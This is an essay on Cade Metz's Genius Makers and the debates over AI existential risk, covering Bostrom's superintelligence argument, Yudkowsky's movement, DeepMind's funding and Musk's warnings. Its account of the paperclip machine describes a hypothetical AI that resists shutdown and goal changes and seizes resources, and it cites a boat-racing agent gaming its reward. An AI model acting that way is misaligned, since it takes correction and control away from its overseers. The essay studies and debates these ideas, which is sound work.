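# How Cade Metz's Genius Makers depicts AI existential-risk advocates and early safety debates

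## The book and its account of Bostrom's Superintelligence

*Genius Makers: The Mavericks Who Brought AI to Google, Facebook, and the World*, published by Dutton in March 2021, is a history of modern artificial intelligence by Cade Metz, a technology correspondent for The New York Times. Metz describes how deep learning went from a neglected academic field to the centre of the technology industry. Deep learning trains neural networks, mathematical systems modelled very loosely on the brain, to do things such as recognise faces by giving them large numbers of examples. Some people in and around the industry, Elon Musk the most famous of them, warned that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. These risk advocates argued that work on reducing that risk should start early. Their best-known text was *Superintelligence: Paths,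 Dangers, Strategies* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford.

In his note on sources for *Genius Makers*, which Mal Warwick quotes in a Goodreads review, Metz writes that he interviewed more than four hundred people during eight years of covering AI for Wired and then the Times, and did more than a hundred further interviews for the book. An appendix called "The Players" lists sixty-one people. Warwick counts seven of them as central, and all seven made their names in AI research. First among them is Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on neural networks through decades when most of his field had given up on them (and who began warning publicly about AI himself in 2023). The writer Calum Chace noted in a review that Metz opens and closes the book with Hinton. In the prologue, Hinton is auctioning his company, which consisted of him and two students. Google bought it for $44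 million.

In a review of *Genius Makers*, Victor Norman (2022) quotes the acknowledgments, where Metz calls it a book "not about the technology of AI but about the people building it". Bostrom did not build AI. He is a philosopher who writes about machines that do not exist yet, so he is likely to enter such a book indirectly, through what the builders and their backers thought of him.

The table of contents on Barnes & Noble's page for *Genius Makers*, which lists twenty-one chapters in four parts, gives a rough idea of how much space each subject gets. The sixth chapter, "Ambition", covers DeepMind, the London laboratory that set out to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI: a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can do. According to Norman's page references, this chapter also includes the two conditions DeepMind set for any sale of the company: its technology would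 not be put to military use, and an independent ethics board would oversee AGI whenever it arrived. The ninth chapter, "Anti-Hype", follows one called "Hype" and runs fifteen pages, with the epigraph "He could produce something evil by accident." The twentieth, "Religion", is about whether AGI will ever arrive. The part between those two chapters, "Turmoil", is largely about harms that AI systems already cause or could cause now: faked photographs, biased software, military contracts and propaganda.

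### What Bostrom argued

The worry predates Bostrom's 2014 book. In a lecture at Gresham College, Yorick Wilks (2019) traced it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 imagined people keeping thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and to I. J. Good, who wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Wilks also thought that science fiction had helped to revive it. Bostrom told Khatchadourian (2015), a reporter for The New Yorker, that he dislikes science fiction. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian located the book's merit in the rigour of analytic philosophy that Bostrom brought to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life, rather than in originality. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a work on catastrophic risks in general and outgrew the rest, according to Ough (2025) in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on the Future of Humanity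 Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford until it closed in 2024.

Bostrom argues against what he calls the "null hypothesis", that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. To succeed, he doesn't have to prove that disaster will happen, only that it is likely enough, and hard enough to prevent, that preparation should begin before the machines exist. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, complained that many newspaper rebuttals missed this and just listed things that current AI could not do.

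The argument starts from the possibility of superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom considers several routes to it, including genetic enhancement and copying human brains into software, and considers AI the most plausible. A digital mind has advantages over a brain because its owners can duplicate it, edit it, and add memory and processing power. He also sees nothing special about the human level of intelligence. Following Eliezer Yudkowsky, another risk advocate, he suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. He is cautious about dates, giving human-level machines a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century.

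An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability that would follow if machines could improve their own design. In Bostrom's account, the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human engineers supply all the effort at a steady rate. But past a crossover point the machine itself supplies most of the effort, and if it does so in proportion to its own intelligence, growth becomes exponential. The first project to reach this stage might get so far ahead of its rivals that it could impose its goals on the world, whatever they were.

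The pace of growth depends on how difficulty, the bottom of the fraction, changes as the machine improves. If difficulty rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. If it rises exponentially, progress becomes very slow, however intelligent the machine is. Yoshua Bengio, one of the seven researchers at the centre of Metz's story, suspected something like that. In a comment that Brundage quotes, he suggested that AI research might hit "a kind of wall" of growing complexity, which could also be why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection, writing that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it", and no single project should be able to outpace everyone else. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that spending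 more money on a technology reliably speeds it up, and found surprisingly little.

Bostrom concedes part of this, writing that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". A sceptical talk on the site Idle Words, also called *Superintelligence*, attributes to him the much stronger claim that an explosion is "inevitable". A slow takeoff would mostly make his argument less urgent, since people would have time to notice and correct mistakes, but his claims about goals do not depend on speed.

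The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. Brundage gives the example of an agent as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such an aim would be very odd in a person, but it isn't contradictory. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

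Together, these two ideas lead to the control problem, which is how to make sure a machine more capable than its makers does what they intend. On this view, the problem has to be solved before such a machine is built, because a machine with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. It would do what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a system told to keep people safe and happy, which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom considers the obvious remedies, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and finds most of them more dangerous than they look. He only sketches the better ones.

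### The paperclip factory

In Bostrom's most famous example, the owners of a paperclip factory give an AI the job of raising output. In Ough's account, the trouble begins if the AI can improve itself in service of that goal. A more intelligent AI would make more paperclips, so it has a reason to improve itself, and an ordinary commercial instruction could start an intelligence explosion.

The machine gets better at finding ways to make paperclips, but nothing in the process adds any concern for people. Orthogonality means that it can keep improving indefinitely without acquiring a different aim. It may well come to understand that its owners wanted to run a profitable business without destroying the planet, but understanding this does not give it a reason to care about what they wanted.

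The machine's sub-goals would include getting more steel, electricity and land, and eventually more matter of any kind, because all of these allow it to make more paperclips. Bostrom has it converting first the Earth and then "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". Its owners will want to stop it at some point, but it will make fewer paperclips if they switch it off than if they can't. An article in Vice describes such motives as "instrumental reasons" to harm humans. Turing's remedy of cutting the power works only if the machine leaves the switch alone. Rewriting the goal fails for the same reason, because the machine would judge the change by its current goal, and a machine that cared about something else would make fewer paperclips.

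The engineers have one chance to get the goal right, before the machine is strong enough to defend it. The argument doesn't depend on paperclips. Bostrom picked a product that nobody could hate or worship, which kept malice out of the story.

### Does the argument read human drives into machines?

Many critics think Bostrom's argument still attributes human traits to machines. In a passage quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people who predict doom assume clever robots would want to depose their masters. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he wrote, arguing that goals are extraneous to intelligence. A critic in Quillette (2024) made a similar case at greater length, granting that doom looks highly likely on Bostrom's premises but calling those premises anthropomorphic. Doom looks less likely if one disputes them.

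Pinker's sentence is nearly the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom also holds that being smart and wanting something are separate matters, and this worries him because it means intelligence doesn't bring decent goals with it. He therefore already answers the charge of anthropomorphism in the book. The paperclip machine has no lust for power or fear of death. It orders steel and resists being switched off because both help it make paperclips. The Bulletin article answers Pinker similarly, saying that no serious expert worries about an "evil" superintelligence.

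The critics can also attribute human traits to AI, the habit they condemn in others. The Quillette piece offers the hope that a "curious" superintelligence might keep a populated Earth as a laboratory while it colonised other planets and mined the asteroid belt, but curiosity about human beings is a rather human trait to expect of it.

This reply answers Pinker's version of the objection, but not a narrower one. Instrumental convergence applies to a system that has a final goal, pursues it in every situation and never has enough. The paperclip machine fits that description because Bostrom stipulated that it does. His example can't show whether engineers would build such a machine, deliberately or by accident, because that depends on how AI systems are made. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to find out, but it doesn't show that any sufficiently clever machine would lead to doom by default.

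### Bostrom in Metz's story

A reporter writing about Bostrom around 2020 could try to explain him, as Khatchadourian had, with details like his smoothies and fourteen office lamps, or treat him as a phenomenon, an eerie man with powerful readers. *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, in The Week, took the second approach and introduced him as "the world's spookiest philosopher". *Superintelligence* was a Times best-seller, Bill Gates and Musk recommended it, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. That influence is relevant evidence in a history of who built AI and who paid for it, but it has no bearing on whether the book's argument is sound.

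Metz's readers seem to have noticed the influence of the warnings about superintelligence, and to associate them mainly with Musk. Norman goes through the book part by part, names a dozen researchers, and attributes the warnings to Musk, whom he calls a "surprising figure" to find on the side of caution. He never mentions Bostrom. Will Byrnes, in a long review on Goodreads, likewise describes the fear of an all-powerful machine as one "promoted by Elon Musk", and tells his readers to pass the popcorn. Reviewers leave things out, so this is weak evidence about how many of Bostrom's premises Metz includes, but it is better evidence about what he emphasizes. A reviewer who had followed the step from paperclips to the off switch might still have dismissed it, but would probably have said what was wrong with it.

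Metz's treatment of large claims in his first chapter, which Random House offers as an extract, is consistent with this. The chapter describes the Perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt showed to reporters in Washington in July 1958. The machine learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. The Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious, and an Oklahoma paper ran the headline that Metz uses as his epigraph, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy That Thinks." Metz reports what everyone said, describes Rosenblatt's jowls and glasses, explains the machine in a few clear sentences, and then says that the idea had been almost abandoned by the early 1970s. He judges claims by what became of them, which is fair for a forecast about the Perceptron but hard to do for a conditional argument about a machine that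 nobody had built by 2021.

It also primes readers to suspect hype. In 2015 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", and Khatchadourian observed that the people who saw no problem with AI tended to be the ones working in it, the group Metz had spent eight years interviewing. But his history is also awkward for confident sceptics, because Marvin Minsky, who did most to discredit neural networks, turned out to be wrong about them. Chace calls him something of a villain in the book. Metz doesn't settle the matter, and Chace regretted that he never gives his own view of how far AI has come.

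The book's comparison of belief in AGI to religion bears directly on Bostrom. In the chapter called "Religion", according to Norman, the roboticist Sergey Levine says this belief drove some researchers forward and was "something like a religion". Levine was talking about people who wanted to build AGI. Six years earlier, Jaron Lanier, a technology writer and Microsoft researcher, had used the same word to Khatchadourian about people who feared it, and thought it was a mistake even to call the disagreement a debate. The comparison fits both groups to the extent that they share a conviction that AGI is coming, but it fits Bostrom's claims about goals much less well, because those concern only what would follow if AGI arrived.

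## Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and the founders of DeepMind

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky, an American writer with no university post, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to work on superhuman AI. Michael Vassar, who ran the institute for a time, told Metz in a conversation that Davis (2025) recorded and published that Bostrom had said most of it first. Vassar thought the two men differed mainly in how they presented their arguments. Bostrom hoped to win people over as a mainstream academic, while Yudkowsky told them the danger was obvious and that they needed to learn to think better.

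Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. He assumed that a mind clever enough to outthink everyone would also work out what was right and act on it, but he gave up that assumption within a few years. If intelligence doesn't bring decent goals with it, reaching superintelligence faster only means sooner building a machine that might have any goal. A writer in the New Statesman (2025), who thinks nobody should treat Yudkowsky as a serious person, remarks on how dramatically he changed his mind. But the change is easy to follow, because he still believed such machines were possible and no longer believed they would be good.

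In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilization "doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own", so the mission was to "just go do it". By friendliness he meant goals that people could safely live with. He wanted to gather people who could identify every theoretical problem that had to be solved to build a safe machine, and to find the money to pay them.

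The AI researcher Ben Goertzel summarized the institute's argument in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010). According to the argument, if someone builds an advanced AGI without a design that provably makes it friendly, it will probably improve itself very fast and probably become a superhuman mind of some arbitrary kind. Most possible kinds don't fit human values well enough to keep people happy, or even alive. Goertzel thought this "makes sense, if you accept the premises", but he didn't accept them.

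### Why the essays came first

Although Yudkowsky thought the world was in danger, he spent much of the late 2000s writing essays about how to think. The essays, which readers call the Sequences, teach people to put probabilities on their beliefs and notice their own biases. A community called the Rationalists formed around the essays and the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky also wrote a 660,000-word Harry Potter novel in which Harry reasons like a scientist, and it drew hundreds more people into the community.

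Metz had found that Yudkowsky planned this. He told Vassar and the others that Yudkowsky had written on SL4, an early mailing list, that he lacked the people he needed to build a friendly AI, that every movement needs a book, and that his would be about rational thinking. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who was also at the table, said that, as she understood it, people made what Yudkowsky saw as elementary mistakes whenever he argued about AI, so he wanted at least twenty people he could have a sensible discussion with. LessWrong at first banned talk of existential risk, which Taylor thought made some sense because it made Yudkowsky look less like a propagandist for his own views.

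Metz asked whether Yudkowsky might have been proselytizing all the same. He might have been doing both. Zack Davis, a blogger who has been in the community since 2008 and has criticised it at length, agreed with Metz that the early readers took up existential risk because they were already following Yudkowsky. Their agreement is therefore rather weak evidence that he was right. On the other hand, teaching converts to find flaws in arguments risks leading them to reject his own. Davis, Taylor and Vassar have all used that training against Yudkowsky himself, and all three still think the danger is real.

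### The Summit and the money for DeepMind

The institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, named after the moment when machines begin to improve themselves beyond human control. An early one brought more than 700 scientists and technology executives to a San Francisco theatre. Chess Daily News named Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and investor, as a principal backer. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported that Thiel called the Singularity the most important economic, political and technological question at the 2009 Summit. It also reported that two hedge fund managers had flown in from London for the weekend. A reporter for The New Atlantis attended a panel discussion between Thiel and Yudkowsky at the same Summit. Thiel said that once he had learned about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky shrugged and said that "it never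 occurred to me not to save the world".

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, needed an investor who would take the idea of AGI seriously. *Genius Makers* includes Thiel, Musk and Google's Larry Page among the rich men whose attention DeepMind attracted. Metz described Yudkowsky's part four years after the book, in the New York Times article *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), where he writes that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010 and so helped to get the company started. Google bought DeepMind less than four years later for $650 million. Metz also lists Legg among the prominent people in AI whom Rationalist philosophy influenced.

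Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, places the decisive drinks at Thiel's home, after the talks at the 2010 Summit. An account that Big Think reproduces in *Singularity Summit 2010* instead describes a reception on Marina Boulevard at the start of the event. These could have been separate evenings, and the difference matters little. The same page includes Vassar's pitch for the conference, that you and everyone you love would either "be killed by robots" or "live forever".

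Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis, differs more importantly in portraying him as already having a mission of his own. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to Pan's (2026) summary of the book. As a doctoral student, Hassabis read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius on whom humanity's survival depends, and felt that someone had finally written a book about him. Mallaby gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. In an interview summarised by Shortform (2026), Mallaby says that Nosek championed DeepMind when most investors saw AI as a dead end, and that Thiel contributed by leaving his partners free to make unpopular bets. Another summary, from Summify, describes tension between Nosek's enthusiasm and Thiel's hands-off approach.

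By Thiel's own account, as reported in a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby, he was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have. He had stopped by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind grew short of money and sold itself to Google.

These accounts are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and Nosek could have pushed the deal through. But they give different impressions of how much the ideas mattered. Metz's sentence makes DeepMind look like an offshoot of Yudkowsky's movement, whereas in Mallaby's version the movement gave an ambitious founder a place to meet a venture fund that liked risky bets. The introduction is good evidence that the Rationalists were close to DeepMind when it was founded, but it doesn't show much about whether Thiel invested because he shared their fears.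 He stopped when the price rose, which suggests that he was thinking like an investor.

### Whose word is "religion"?

Thiel uses the most literal religious language in this story. In a closed-door lecture in September 2025, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite bent on stopping all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once helped to fund. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes the remark from recordings.

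Metz's comparison is milder. In *Genius Makers*, Levine, an insider, used it to describe people who wanted to build AGI, but by 2025 Metz was applying it to the people who fear AGI.

Many Rationalists have refused to speak to Metz since a dispute over Slate Star Codex, a blog that many of them read. In 2020 he was preparing an article about the blog when its pseudonymous author shut it down and said that the Times was about to reveal his name. Metz said he had easily found the name, Scott Siskind, online, as The Verge's *Go read this New York Times report on SlateStarCodex* recounts. *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (Metz, 2021) came out a month before the book and presented the blog as a window into the minds of technology leaders. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021), a friend of the blog, took the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug"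 to dangerous beliefs. He half agreed, since people who learn to think for themselves will sometimes think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* counted about half a dozen separate questions in the dispute, including whether it was right to publish the name and whether the article misrepresented the blog. Metz called the Rationalists' refusal to speak to him "cult-like behavior" in 2025, while Vassar called it a response to oppression.

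The August 2025 article is about Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where the Rationalists meet. Metz twice calls it a temple in his own voice. He likens a weekly reading group on the Sequences to Bible study and writes of the community's "near-religious concerns" about AI. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theology professor, tells him that religion is text, story and ritual, and that all three apply here. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, asks how much more "cult-y" the community would have to be to count as a cult, and says that such groups get people to neglect present problems for "some fantastical future". Epstein makes his own case for the comparison in an essay titled *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who lived at Lighthaven for a summer, is the only former resident in the article who comes near the comparison. She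 says that it all "feels mythic" and compares it with the Manhattan Project.

So the religious words in the article come from Metz and from two outsiders whose profession is religion. When Davis raised this sort of complaint with him eight days later, Metz answered that people who had been in the community for decades "use the same language" or stronger. Davis published the interview as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025).

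He had a point, and Davis's own words support it. At seventeen Davis had written in a diary that dreams of a "technotopia" were a lot like religious stories of salvation, only more plausible. In October 2025 Davis told Metz that the movement had turned into a "doomsday cult", and conceded that its arguments over what the Sequences really mean are like religious ones. People who want to build AGI often make the comparison too. In a later article by Metz, quoted in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026), Jeremy Nixon, co-founder of a San Francisco house for AI programmers, says he has met a generation of scientists who gave up traditional religion in favour of technology. The philosopher Émile Torres says the builders and the doomsayers share one futuristic faith, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

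The shared text, the winter solstice ceremony with songs, and the story about the end of the world are decent evidence about how these people live and what holds them together. They don't show whether belief in coming AGI rests on faith, just as a hospital's choir and founding legend wouldn't show whether its medicine works. To answer that, one has to look at the reasons people give for the belief and at what they do when those reasons fail.

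### A brick and a machine

Davis mainly objected to a sentence in Metz's audio commentary on the Lighthaven article, in which Metz said there was no hard evidence that AI would soon match the human brain and called the claim "an argument based on faith". Davis replied that people had written hundreds of thousands of words of careful reasoning for the claim. "That's an argument", said Metz, adding that nobody knew how to build such a machine and people were saying it would arrive in a year or two.

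Davis then cited METR, a research group that tests AI models. It had found that the length of the tasks the models could complete, measured by how long a person would need, was doubling every seven months. Metz answered that the same group had found AI tools slowing programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop. Both replies are reasonable arguments about the evidence, and Davis pointed out that there would have been nothing to complain about if Metz had printed them.

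A reader who commented on the interview defended Metz's wording on the grounds that many Times readers are religious, and "near-religious" may suggest to them only that a concern is grave and morally demanding. This defence works for the article but not for the commentary, where "faith" comes directly after a statement that the evidence is missing.

Davis also brought up Geoffrey Hinton, the hero of *Genius Makers*, who puts the existential threat at more than 50 per cent and whose concern clearly didn't come from Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz, who broke the story of Hinton's warning, said that he had pushed back on much of it and that many of Hinton's own students disagreed. But disagreement among experts is a reason to report both sides as uncertain rather than to describe one side's view as faith.

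In an email a week later, Davis tried to explain the philosophy behind this. Metz had said on a podcast in 2021 that since nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want". Davis objected that probabilities limit what a forecaster can claim much more than that. A forecaster who says 70 per cent should be right about seven times in ten, and the more confident she is that bond prices will rise, the less confident she can be that they will fall. The Rationalists apply the same rule to things that have never happened. Davis added that doubting trend lines was itself an uncertain judgement about the future, and that Yudkowsky shares this doubt because he too expects AI to advance in jumps.

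Metz wrote back that Davis had explained the position well and that other people's positions deserved a place too. On 2 October he and Davis met Vassar and Taylor, with Yudkowsky's new book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the table. Metz said that a machine could obviously do great harm, but that a brick could just as obviously fall on his head when he leaves the house, and he doesn't stay indoors. Vassar said that the probabilities were different, and Metz asked for the probability that AI would kill him that day.

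Taylor tried to estimate the chance that superintelligence arrives today and kills people. Suppose it arrives on a random day in the next hundred years. The chance that it arrives today is then about one in 36,500. If there is a 50% chance that it kills people when it arrives, the chance of both happening today is about one in 73,000. An American's risk of dying on the road on a given day is closer to one in three million.

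Metz did not accept the exercise, saying that "a brick exists" but the AI in question might not. Davis and Vassar replied that a brick that happens to fall just as he steps outside may not exist either.

They were right about that, but Metz was right that the cases differ, because falling objects and road deaths can be counted from records and there are no past superintelligences to count. Taylor's answer depends almost entirely on her assumptions, including that superintelligence will certainly arrive within a century and is as likely to come today as on any given day in 2090 (she said herself that this wasn't exactly right). Someone who gives it only a one in a hundred chance of arriving by then gets about one in seven million, which would make traffic the greater danger. A forecaster's record on weather or elections may also be a poor guide to how well she judges something without precedent.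 So Metz's contrast is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but not to put the number near zero. When he asked why anyone should devote a life to preventing something improbable, Davis answered that they didn't think it was improbable.

Metz touched on a better objection when he noted that people in this circle had been saying the same thing since 2008 and applying it to each new technology in turn. A conclusion does start to look like a creed if it stays the same however the evidence changes, and Taylor partly agreed. She thought it was still an open question, to be settled by experiment, whether present language models have the kind of goals that Yudkowsky's general argument assumes. She and Davis both found the most alarming short-term forecasts hard to take seriously. Taylor also recalled that Yudkowsky had recently admitted he was wrong to expect AI to move quickly from the level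 of a village idiot to beyond Einstein's, since it had instead lingered around human level.

The admission supports both sides. Yudkowsky gave up a premise because the facts went against it, as someone drawing an inference would. But he had also just published a book whose title leaves little room for doubt, so losing the premise doesn't seem to have weakened his conclusion much. On balance, Davis has the stronger argument about the word "faith", because the case for coming AGI, and for its danger, consists of premises that outsiders can examine and reject, as Goertzel did in 2010. Davis would still say that not every believer treats the case that way, and he complains that Yudkowsky now thinks it naive to expect him to account for his contradictions.

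Metz is writing a book about this community. In an email, Davis describes it as the story of how an internet ideology that hardly anyone has heard of drove the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October Davis said that Metz's newspaper articles had not been giving the fuller picture. "The book is different", Metz replied, though he warned that he would not write it solely from Davis's point of view. No publisher appears to have announced the book by early December 2026.

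## Musk's warnings and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference

Elon Musk began to worry about AI after talking to Demis Hassabis, who was trying to build it at DeepMind. They met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory. Over lunch, Musk explained that he wanted a colony on Mars in case of disaster on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines might follow the colonists there. *Ego, fear and money*, a Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that Musk was speechless. Walter Isaacson, who tells the same story in *The control key* (2023), writes that Musk was silent for almost a minute. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind, which Isaacson describes as "a way to monitor what it was doing".

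Musk normally refused to invest in companies he didn't run, but he had made an exception for DeepMind. Late in 2013, he heard that Google was planning to buy it. He and Luke Nosek, who had championed DeepMind at Thiel's fund, tried to buy it themselves and failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. Google completed its purchase in January 2014. Musk made money on the sale but lost whatever influence he had over the company.

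### Nukes, a demon and a dinner in Palo Alto

Musk made his worry public in 2014. On 2 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", according to Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype*, an anonymous web history that shares a chapter title with Metz's book. The demon illustrates the control problem better than the nuclear weapon does, because a magician who summons a demon wrongly believes that he can control it, while a nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody fires it.

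In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, a Times article published almost three years before *Genius Makers*, Metz (2018) reduces Musk's fears to the idea that machines smarter than people "could turn against us", and refers readers to The Terminator and The Matrix. This leaves out Bostrom's point that a machine can do great harm without being hostile. But it isn't unfair to Musk, who testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026 that he wanted to avoid a Terminator outcome and get one like Star Trek (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

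Mark Zuckerberg thought Musk was being an alarmist. On 19 November 2014 he hosted Musk for dinner at his home in Palo Alto, with two of Facebook's top AI researchers and two other executives. They tried to change Musk's mind and failed. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous", Musk told the table, as Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, remembered it. Metz's article quotes this line but none of the replies. Chace quotes the book's unflattering description of Zuckerberg, which mentions his "almost robotic demeanour" and a clicking in his throat that seems like a glitch in the machine.

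Zuckerberg and other sceptics later made their case in public, and it is a good one. In 2014 neural networks could label photographs, but nobody had a design for a machine with general intelligence, so safety work done that early might well concern the wrong machine. Oren Etzioni was still making a version of this point in March 2018, when he said at an Amazon conference in Palm Springs that current systems were too limited for superintelligence to be worth much worry.

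Zuckerberg said in 2017 that panicking so early could threaten the benefits of self-driving cars and medical AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives a figure of about 32,000 American road deaths a year. If self-driving cars could halve that number, a scare that delayed them by one year would lead to about 16,000 more deaths from an existing danger. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told the podcaster Sam Harris at Palm Springs, "This is something you have made up", implying that nobody could ever prove Harris's warning right or wrong.

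The point about the harm done by delay is a strong argument against panic and against any rule that would hold up useful machines. It is a much weaker argument against paying some researchers to study the control problem, which wouldn't delay self-driving cars. The point about limited systems depends on experts noticing in time when the systems are no longer limited. In January 2016 LeCun said that a machine able to beat a professional at the board game Go was unlikely to exist. Two weeks later DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion months earlier.

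Brooks was right that nobody can test a prediction of extinction in advance, but researchers can test parts of the reasoning on a small scale. OpenAI trained a system to win points in a boat-racing game, and it did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. This was a harmless example of the control problem.

A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Metz describes the call under the heading "The Imperfect Messenger". He also finds it "remarkable" that a man so frightened of AI should scold reporters for ignoring the deaths that self-driving cars could prevent. This is less odd than Metz makes it sound, because a self-driving car won't outwit its makers. Musk could want such cars, as Zuckerberg did, and fear superintelligence without contradicting himself.

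### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk had been friends with Larry Page of Google for more than a decade and often stayed at his house. Page was relaxed about machines overtaking people. In Isaacson's account, he said that this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and asked why machine consciousness should be worth less than human consciousness. He accused Musk of being a "speciesist", biased in favour of his own species, and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human.

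Musk and Page both thought machines might replace people, but they disagreed about whether that would be a loss. In his reply, Musk accepted Page's charge without answering his question, though Bostrom's book, which Musk had recommended, offered a better answer. Metz and colleagues report Page as saying that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. But the winner would only have to be the best at getting resources. Bostrom's paperclip machine could win without being conscious or caring about anything Page valued. The harshest remark attributed to Page, that human extinction would be fine as long as AI survived, comes only from Musk's testimony, as reported in Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

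Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place it at a three-day party for his 44th birthday in July 2015, where some of the thirty or so guests gathered by a fire pit to listen. Musk also dated it to 2015 in court. His testimony is imperfect evidence because he gave it eleven years later in support of a lawsuit, but together with the guests' accounts it makes 2015 more likely.

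That date conflicts with Musk's account of OpenAI's origin. He told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". But *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email of 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman proposed the project to Musk. That was more than a month before the July party, so the insult can't have prompted the proposal. It could still have hardened Musk's resolve, since he later called it "the last straw", which implies earlier grievances. Isaacson says that Musk had been raising the subject with Page almost obsessively since 2012, so they may well have had much the same row at both parties.

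The order of events affects how we understand Musk's motives. In Isaacson's version, the quarrel helps explain why Musk tried to keep Google from getting DeepMind. In the Times version, it helps explain why he founded a competitor. The epigraph of Metz's "Anti-Hype" chapter, "He could produce something evil by accident", fits both versions, because Musk thought Page was careless rather than wicked.

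### San Juan, January 2015

Six weeks after the dinner, Musk spoke at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded the year before, organised it. In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, Tegmark recalled that the conversation about AI had become "completely dysfunctional". He said outsiders such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried, while researchers either weren't thinking about the risks or feared that the worriers would hurt their funding. Each group thought the other was crazy or reckless. Tegmark's invitation to the conference showed a man digging his car out of the snow, next to a photograph of the hotel beach.

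The stated aim was to find research directions that would increase the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls", a phrase that Galef (2015) repeated a few days later in *AI Conference*, the institute's notice. The organisers kept journalists out, and participants could not repeat one another's remarks without permission. Most speakers have since posted their slides, but the programme has none for Musk, so any account of what he said depends on people's memories.

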